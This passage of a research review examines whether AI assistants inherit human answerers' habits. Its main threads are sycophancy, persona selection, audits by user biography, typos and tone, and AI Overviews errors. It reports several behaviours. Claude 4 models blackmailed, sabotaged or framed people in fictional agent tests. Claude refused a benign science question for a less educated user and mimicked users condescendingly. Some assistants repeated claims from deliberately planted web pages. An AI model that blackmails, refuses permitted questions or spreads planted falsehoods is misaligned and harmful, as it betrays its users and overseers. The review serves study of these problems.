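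Evidence from inside the models supports the distinction. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a small set of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion to where the model picks an answer. Switching off these heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions but hardly affected accuracy on ordinary questions. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

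Post-training can still help models resist wrong suggestions. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models on two-option questions that the models could already answer. Across matched pairs, a suggestion or bribe for the wrong option changed the answer in 23.3% of cases before post-training and 16.3% afterward. The benefit was reliable only in larger models. The post-trained model did better under the most damaging kind of pressure in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer.

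Post-trained models did better mainly because they were more confident. They started with a much larger lead for the right answer, so the same pressure was less likely to overturn it. Relative to the spread of their own leads, they were no less sensitive to pressure than the pretrained models. Larger leads would also make wrong answers harder for users to correct.

Judges may also favor length, as the raters in the Minnesota experiment on question-answering sites seem to have done. A reward model trained on similar ratings would give long answers high rewards, and training with it would then lengthen answers whether or not the extra text helped. Length would then be a poor measure of an assistant's effort, though it was a reasonable one for people at Google Answers, who had to spend time to write more.

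### Jokes and effort

The evidence on jokes is less direct than the evidence on accuracy. It comes mainly from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied where an assistant's normal persona lies among the others a model can produce. The researchers told three post-trained models to play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a pirate or a ghost, and recorded the average internal state for each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the state during ordinary replies to get a direction from other characters toward the Assistant.

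Joking and lazy characters were among those least like the Assistant. The fool was one of the five least similar roles in Gemma and Llama, the comedian was one of the five in Qwen, and the procrastinator was the least similar in Llama. In the same analysis of personality traits, "flippant" and "irreverent" were among the least similar in Qwen and Llama, as was "sarcastic" in Llama, while "meticulous" was among the most similar in Qwen and "conscientious" in Gemma. This fits the expectation that post-training makes unrequested jokes and careless answers unlikely. But Lu and colleagues compared internal states and didn't count jokes, and a helpful persona can also make a joke if it misjudges the mood.

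In long simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away during emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Technical questions and practical how-to questions were among the messages that kept them close. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply would be to the Assistant persona. If the same holds for forum questions, the old personas are less likely to return for the kind of question people ask on Stack Overflow than for personal or open-ended ones.

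A control experiment by De Marez and colleagues bears on the question of effort. The user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a person with a PhD or a professor, without suggesting an answer. For each claim, the models changed right answers to wrong ones less than 1% of the time, averaged over all 56 models. At least 23 of these were pretrained models, so even if they accounted for all the changed answers, their average rate would be under 2.5%. Post-training therefore had little quality matching to remove in this setting.

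The setting was narrow, however, because the models only had to choose between two options and already favored the right one. A model that chooses the right option for a child could still write that child a vaguer or less thorough answer. A user can also mention being a child in careful prose, so the result is little evidence of how models respond to spelling mistakes or missing details. The earlier tests with typing errors don't resolve that question, because the errors also made the questions harder to read.

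Larger leads could also make post-trained models appear less sensitive to careless prompts. Suppose a careless prompt reduces the right answer's lead by 1 on the logarithmic scale. A pretrained model with a lead of 0.5 would change its answer, while a post-trained model with a lead of 5 would not. Their accuracy would differ even though the prompt affected both equally. Researchers comparing the two versions should therefore measure the change in the lead as well as the number of wrong answers. The three OLMo 3 versions would be well suited to this test, because comparing them could show whether example answers or rewards caused the difference.

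### Selecting a persona or teaching something new

Two accounts of post-training lead to different expectations about old habits. The LIMA experiment used only 1,000 example answers to test the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style to use when answering users. The persona selection account applies a similar idea to character, holding that the expert, the guesser and the joker all remain in the model and that post-training determines which one normally answers.

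There is good evidence that the other personas survive post-training. Lu and colleagues told models to act as characters who would be likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format. It continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a pretrained model would. They also describe internal features that respond to sarcasm in pretraining text and make an assistant sarcastic when researchers activate them. So models can still joke after post-training, which is useful when people ask them to.

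The Assistant also seems to draw on characters that existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant direction from post-trained models and added it to the internal states of pretrained ones. When the pretrained models completed sentences such as "My job is to", they more often described helpful professions such as therapist and consultant. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model toward the Assistant persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

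Persona selection also helps explain some side effects of training. Marks and colleagues discuss models that learned to give wrong answers to medical questions and then behaved harmfully in unrelated conversations. They suggest that each wrong answer counted as evidence that the Assistant was malicious or sarcastic. If they are right, a joke or a deliberately bad answer in the post-training examples could do more damage than teaching one falsehood, because the model could return to imitating the kind of person who writes such answers.

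Marks and colleagues note that pretraining data includes both good and bad programs. A pretrained model may be able to write good code but often produce worse code because bad code is more likely in that context. The account predicts that post-training can improve the model's code without teaching it any new programming. Such a gain would reduce the model's tendency to match the quality of its context.

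But selection can't explain everything post-training does. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during later training. They also cite contrary evidence from a study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. How much a model can learn in post-training probably depends on the task and the amount of training. Marks and colleagues expect longer post-training to make models less like their pretrained versions.

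Post-training also changes how the model predicts text outside the Assistant's turns. In another test by Marks and colleagues, the user promised to flip a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. The model predicted how the user's sentence would end. In one example, it gave the result that would select the preferred task an 88% chance and the other result 1%, while its pretrained version typically gave each result about a 50% chance. If post-training had only chosen who speaks for the Assistant, it should not have changed the model's predictions about the coin flip.

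Post-training also changed how Llama models represent truth, making sycophantic lies look less like other untruths inside the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes simple classifiers that learned to detect several kinds of untruth from a model's internal state. They recognized sycophantic lies better in pretrained Llama models than in post-trained ones. In two of the models, the score fell from 0.74 to about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

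Models' habit of backing down when asked "Are you sure?" is harder to classify. It was largely absent from the pretrained models that Yao and colleagues tested, so post-training might have taught it. Or post-training might have brought out a character the models had already learned, since pretraining text includes many apologetic customer-service workers. Either way, a weakness that looks human doesn't necessarily come from the people who answer questions on websites.

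### Whether new behavior carries over

If old habits survive post-training, they could return in situations it didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with ethical behavior instead of answer quality. It used fictional scenarios in which an AI system could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals. Claude 4 models had sometimes done such things, although they behaved well in ordinary conversations.

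Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's training in good behavior consisted of chat, but in the scenarios the model worked on its own with software tools. They hypothesize that when training doesn't cover a situation well, a model tends to revert to what its pretraining text makes likely, which in this case was a story about a dangerous AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

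The team trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well, but the rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. But training on examples like the tests didn't reduce bad behavior in a separate, broader audit.

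Examples from a different situation, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, carried over better. Training on them matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The team had Claude revise each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate of bad behavior was 19%.

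A similar gap could exist for careless questions. An assistant trained to answer misspelled trivia questions carefully might pass a test on those questions while still giving hasty answers to vague requests for advice. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that examples explaining why a confused or unskilled person deserves a good answer would carry over to more kinds of questions, though they didn't test this.

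They also tried changing the model's predictions before post-training by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the reduction lasted through later training with rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical post-training examples if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

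OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AI systems made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about good AI systems scored similarly to models trained on documents about bad ones. Differences in later training may explain part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues next rewarded their model for harmless behavior, which would reinforce what the documents taught, while OpenAI next trained its model to reason.

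## Audits and incidents involving released assistants

Companies that sell assistants rarely release the pretrained models behind them, so outside researchers usually can't compare the two. They can instead audit the assistant by changing one thing about the user or the wording and checking whether the answers get worse. An audit measures what users receive, including the effects of hidden instructions and web searches. It provides weaker evidence about causes, because a worse answer could come from pretraining, post-training or something the company added afterward.

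### Who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether assistants answer some people less accurately than others. They placed a short biography before each multiple-choice question, as if the user were introducing themselves, and told the model to reply with one of the options. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the questions in TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Perez and colleagues had tried a simpler version in 2022, with users described as either "very educated" or "very uneducated".

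The first set of biographies varied education and English proficiency together. The educated native speaker was a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. The less educated users were Jimmy, who fixes old cars in a small Texas town and writes in dialect, and Alexei, who fishes near a Russian village and writes in broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama 3 and too small to be reliable for GPT-4. Less educated non-native speakers generally got the least accurate answers.

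Jimmy and Alexei differ from the neuroscientist in much more than education. A language model wrote the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. A follow-up experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with very similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

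| Model and test | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
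| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

With these more careful pairs, GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama 3 lost between 12 and 23 percentage points on the science questions whichever biography it was given, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. The presence of any biography probably lowered its accuracy. Only Claude was less accurate for the less educated user in every pair. The gap was about 2 points for the Americans but 11 and 26 points for the Iranians, so education mattered much more for the Iranian users.

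Part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals, which did not count as correct answers. Across the experiments, Claude declined 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. One science question was which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. Claude answered "nuclear" when there was no biography, but told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

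Claude clearly had the right answer and withheld it, so in a broad sense it gave a worse answer than it could have. But this looks more like a stereotype triggering its safety training than like a forum member not making an effort.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 rarely refused, so their lower accuracy in the first experiment needs another explanation. Within TruthfulQA, their accuracy for less educated users fell significantly only on the questions that Lin and colleagues had selected because GPT-3 answered them incorrectly. The biographies may have made these models more likely to repeat misconceptions, although the selected questions could also be easier to get wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that human raters without much expertise rewarded answers that confirmed their own beliefs, a form of sycophancy that would hurt less educated users most.

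### Answers in the user's own voice

In the study's most quoted result, the team read the models' refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users. The share was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. The 43.74% appears to be a share of those refusals, not of all Claude's responses. If so, and if the American and foreign users asked equally many questions, such language appeared in about 3% of Claude's replies to less educated users.

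Some of the published examples look more like an impression of a user than mockery of one. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude opened with a stage direction about speaking in "simple, broken English" and said that people in its village don't worry about such complicated money matters. In another reply, it said it knew more about car repair and whittling, which were Jimmy's hobbies, than about biology.

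Claude seems to have mixed up the person asking with the person answering. A pretrained model might well do this, because if a text begins with Jimmy introducing himself, the most likely next speaker is Jimmy. The mix-up may be the clearest sign in any of these audits of a pretraining habit surviving in a released assistant. At least some of the time, it affected Claude's voice more than its knowledge. One reply addressed the user as Alexei and correctly told him, in broken English, that the answer was a bar graph.

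Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of an AI conference in March 2026, but these results still describe assistants from 2024.

### Later models

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a repeat on later models. It tested six models, ranging from Claude Sonnet 3 to Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, by putting one-sentence descriptions of the user before questions from five factual tests. Some descriptions came from a public collection and were unrelated to the question. The models wrote the rest on request, describing, for instance, a high school student with a science project or someone who believes whatever Wikipedia says. The main experiments instructed each model to be an objective question-answering assistant.

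The table compares two Claude models on trivia questions and on questions about biomedical research. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Description of the user | Sonnet 3, trivia | Sonnet 3.5, trivia | Sonnet 3, biomedical | Sonnet 3.5, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 92.8 | 40.2 | 53.2 |
| Unrelated to the question | 60.0 | 92.3 | 18.1 | 44.1 |
| High authority on the subject | 84.2 | 92.9 | 44.6 | 56.2 |
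| Low authority on the subject | 86.2 | 92.8 | 49.2 | 57.6 |
| Lowest reading level | 84.4 | 92.5 | 31.0 | 51.1 |
| Skeptical | 78.3 | 91.2 | 31.4 | 39.7 |
| Credulous | 49.4 | 92.3 | 29.4 | 41.4 |

The low-authority users did not receive worse answers than the experts, as we would expect if the models were matching the user's expertise. Both models did slightly better for the students on the biomedical questions, and Sonnet 3 also did so on trivia. This agrees with the test of 56 open models in which claiming to be a child or a professor changed almost no answers.

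Reading level had more effect. On very hard science questions, Sonnet 3.5 was right 54.7% of the time with no description of the user and 48.5% of the time for users with the lowest reading level. Akpinar and colleagues say that the Sonnet models often gave such users wrong answers or steered them to simpler material. This is the closest result in the study to quality matching, though Sonnet 3.5's accuracy hardly changed on trivia.

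To find out what went wrong with the unrelated descriptions, a researcher working with Claude Sonnet 3.5 sorted 2,000 cases in which the description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something. In 206, it refused to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model told a user described as a professional swimmer that the inventor of the hovercraft had nothing to do with swimming. In 35 cases, the model took on the user's identity, as Claude Opus had done with Jimmy. For example, a model given an orthodontist's description said it mainly knew about dentistry and couldn't name the river that flows through the Iron Gate gorge.

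These strange mistakes look like side effects of training a model to pay attention to its user. A person answering questions online wouldn't make most of them. For example, a forum member who knows who invented the hovercraft doesn't usually ask whether the asker swims.

The descriptions affected the stronger models less. On the biomedical questions, an unrelated description of the user lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by about 3 points, Llama 4's by about 4 and Sonnet 3.5's by about 9, compared with 22 for Sonnet 3. The model under test wrote most of the descriptions, so some of the differences between models for the other kinds of user could come from differences in the descriptions. All of these models are well behind the current ones. The trend suggests that a newer assistant would react less to a user's biography, but this is a guess until somebody repeats the test.

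### Typing errors in medical messages

Few users would state their biography before asking a trivia question. Typing errors are much more common, and a model that reacts to them could have serious consequences in medicine.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the style of patients' messages but not the clinical facts. According to MIT News, the changes included typos, extra white space, missing gender markers, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language. The team gave the original and altered messages to four models, including GPT-4, and compared the recommendations with human-validated answers. Medical Economics reports that the models were 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem themselves when the messages were noticeably altered.

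This error can cause harm, since a person who needs a doctor may stay at home. It is less clear whether the error is a response to carelessness. A patient who writes "I think it might hurt more at night" is indicating how sure they are, and a doctor could reasonably take that into account. Missing gender markers aren't careless either. Extra white space is the cleanest test because it contains no information about the patient, but a change caused by white space could also be plain fragility, like the effect of replacing spaces with tabs in the Copilot experiment.

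*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models and clinicians on similar altered cases and found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did in response to language style and gender. So the models probably didn't learn this sensitivity by imitating doctors' decisions. They could have learned it from less formal sources such as forums, where people often suggest home remedies. A model might associate chatty, misspelled messages with that kind of advice. To test this, researchers would have to check whether forum members give such advice more often in reply to sloppy messages, then vary how much of that text a model trains on.

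The effects of writing quality also vary by task, which makes a single explanation harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues tested open models on writing requests and found that, against the general trend, fiction prompts with richer vocabulary received lower-rated stories. Among requests with similar meanings, those with better spelling and punctuation received better responses, but those with better grammar received slightly worse ones. If the assistants simply matched the user's skill, their responses should have improved with better grammar too.

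### Politeness, tips and threats

Chatbot users have long shared advice about saying "please" to the model, offering it a tip or threatening it. A model has no use for money, so if offering a tip did change its answer, the most likely reason would be that it had learned from text in which people respond to rewards.

Such tricks are hard to test because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) therefore asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a set of difficult science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each version of the prompt. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

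On some questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points between the version with "please" and the other version. With 100 attempts at each version, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so a 60-point difference can't be luck. But the differences went in both directions and balanced out across the whole set. The wording clearly affected accuracy, but apparently not because it was polite. If courtesy improved the model's answers, accuracy should have been higher with "please" on most questions.

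Smaller experiments could easily reach opposite conclusions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 questions, each in five tones, and found that ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly when they were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude. They found the difference statistically significant, but it amounts to only two questions out of 50. Rewording can have a large effect on a single question, so another set of 50 might easily favor politeness.

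*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) covers a wider range of subjects and models. Neutral and very polite prompts generally led to more accurate answers than very rude ones, but most differences weren't statistically significant. Rudeness significantly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in only a few humanities subjects, particularly philosophy and professional law. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect in any subject. When the researchers combined all the subjects, the effects shrank substantially for every model.

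The effects of tone seem larger when researchers judge the general quality of a response. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) used 1,500 prompts in three languages and found that politeness raised average quality by up to 11%. The effect varied by language and model, and the GPT model held up better than Llama when the user was hostile. A response can also score lower on quality without being less accurate, for example if it is curt.

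*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later study with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when the tone was threatening. The researchers conjecture that the threat caused the system to spend more computation on the question. If they are right, the threat worked through a product feature that controls when the model thinks longer, not through an inherited fear of punishment.

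Higher pay did not clearly improve answers at Google Answers, and polite questions did not get significantly longer answers at Mahalo Answers. A model that had copied those people faithfully would hardly react to tips or politeness. So the lack of a consistent effect of tips or politeness in models isn't much evidence against inheritance.

The early demonstrations of tipping, in which someone offered a model money and then posted its better reply, are even weaker evidence. The model's answers vary so much that a few replies can't establish that the tip caused the improvement.

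### Easy questions, asked again

Current assistants make far fewer mistakes than those tested in most of these audits. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that people find easy, on topics such as basic arithmetic, everyday physics and what is in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

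The top five models almost never lacked the ability, since they reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. The same problem was much worse in weaker models, and for one of the 18 the two measures differed by 80 percentage points.

As with TruthfulQA, these figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use because of how the questions were chosen. Each family started from a question that at least one of five recent models had gotten wrong at least once in four attempts, and the team wanted failures that would look absurd. The 96% to 98% is more impressive because the questions were selected this way.

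Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on this test. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colors of certain letters in a neon sign. People rarely get these wrong, so a model that miscounts the mugs hasn't picked up a popular error from a website. Most of the remaining failures therefore seem unrelated to the habits of human answerers.

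The inconsistency also makes it harder to audit the effects of careless wording. If a researcher asks a question once in neat English and once with typos, and only the first answer is right, the typos may be to blame, but the model might also have failed on a second neat version. The researcher can conclude that careless wording matters only after trying several neat versions and finding that the careless ones do worse.

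### Programming questions from Stack Overflow

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow programming questions with people's answers to the same questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's. Current models write much better code, so that figure is now of historical interest. It also can't be compared directly with the security audits of human answers, because those looked only for security flaws.

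The study's findings about readers have aged better. Twelve people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time, and ten of the twelve said they cared most about correctness. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. They overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, apparently because the answers were thorough and well written.

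Twelve people is a small group, but their difficulty also appears in Stack Overflow's votes on insecure code, and it limits what a reward model can learn from human rankings. Spelling mistakes and a grumpy tone in a forum answer at least give readers a reason to check it.

A repeat with current models should also use questions posted after each model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may have already seen the human answers, and the test would partly measure its memory.

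### The glue on the pizza

One incident can establish that a failure is possible, but we can't estimate how often it happens from a collection of screenshots, because people share the funniest ones.

The best-known case happened in May 2024, soon after Google started showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are short AI-written summaries above its search results. When somebody searched for help with cheese that wouldn't stick to pizza, the summary suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Readers traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted about eleven years earlier.

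Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave the company's explanation in a blog post at the end of that month. She wrote that AI Overviews are tied to Google's search system, so they don't rely only on what a model learned in training, and that they are supposed to summarize the top results. She blamed most of the errors on misread questions, misread language on web pages or a shortage of good pages on a subject, and admitted that some summaries had featured sarcastic or trolling posts from forums.

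Google's explanation implies that the joke about glue on pizza reached the answer through retrieval, not pretraining. Google has an interest in describing its own failures kindly, and outsiders couldn't switch off the search to see what the model would have written alone. But other evidence supports the explanation. The summary reproduced an odd detail, the eighth of a cup, from a single obscure comment. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so an old joke with few copies is unlikely to be memorized. A question about pizza also has thousands of ordinary answers that would normally outweigh one about glue.

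Google responded by limiting the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users in its summaries, which is also consistent with the joke having come from a web page rather than from pretraining. Those limits can keep out a joke on a web page without any change to the model, but they wouldn't remove one that the model had learned in pretraining.

The error was partly the model's. The comment was in its input, and it failed to recognize that the comment was a joke, or at least that glue isn't food. This is almost the reverse of inheriting a sense of humor, because the system repeated the commenter's joke as serious advice.

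Another summary from that month recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Its source was an article from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, which a geology software company had republished on its website. Few serious sources discuss how many rocks to eat, so the search had few other results to draw on. The republished article also lacked the newspaper's name, the clearest sign that it was a joke.

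### Later jokes and planted pages

Similar cases kept appearing. The BBC reported in 2025 that Ben Black, who runs a local news site in Wales, had found Google's AI presenting his 2020 April Fools' story as real. The story claimed that the town of Cwmbran held a world record for its number of roundabouts. A local reader could have guessed from the date that it was a joke, but not someone who saw only the summary.

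In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately got AI assistants to repeat a false claim, with little effort. Germain published a page on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, with Germain in first place and an invented championship as evidence. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to people who asked. Their answers sometimes mentioned that it might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it wasn't satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat the ranking more seriously.

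The invented championship couldn't have come from pretraining, because the page was less than a day old. It therefore demonstrates retrieval more clearly than the glue example, whose source had been on the web for years before the model was built. It was also easy to fool a search tool on this question, because no other page covered the subject.

People also plant pages for more serious purposes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5% using a different set of questions. They also found that chatbots tended to cite the network when more reliable sites had little on the subject.

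Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help promoting it. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it overestimates how often ordinary users would see these claims.

The glue comment did its damage because the model used it as a source. Jokes on question-answering sites can therefore reach users even if post-training has removed all joking from the model's own behavior. A better-behaved persona wouldn't prevent that unless the model also became better at assessing the reliability of its sources.

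### ChatGPT in December

One odd claim is that ChatGPT inherited a habit tied to the time of year. In late 2023, users complained that it had become lazy, leaving parts of a program for them to write or giving them an outline when they had asked for the whole thing. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in early December, saying that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the change wasn't intentional.

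Some users proposed that the model was doing less work because of the holidays. ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the current date. If people write less or put off work in December, a model could have learned that pattern and reproduced it when given the date. Pretraining doesn't rule this out, since models can use a date, like any other text, to predict what comes next.

Rob Lynch, a software developer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task repeatedly, telling it that the month was either May or December. Across 477 replies for each month, the December replies were about 5% shorter on average, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist, then tried to reproduce the result with a smaller sample and found no significant difference, but that sample may have been too small to detect a 5% effect.

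Even if the difference Lynch found was real, it came from one task and two months. May might have produced unusually long replies, or the two dates might have changed the model's output for reasons unrelated to holidays, much as "please" and "I order" did on single science questions. Length is also a poor measure of what users were complaining about, which was missing code, because a program that is 5% shorter may be just as good. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would reduce the laziness, but it did not confirm that the date was a cause.

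A proper test would use many tasks and all twelve months, and graders would check whether the work was finished. Researchers would also need to check whether people on sites like Stack Overflow write shorter or less complete answers in December, because if they don't, there may be no habit for the model to inherit.
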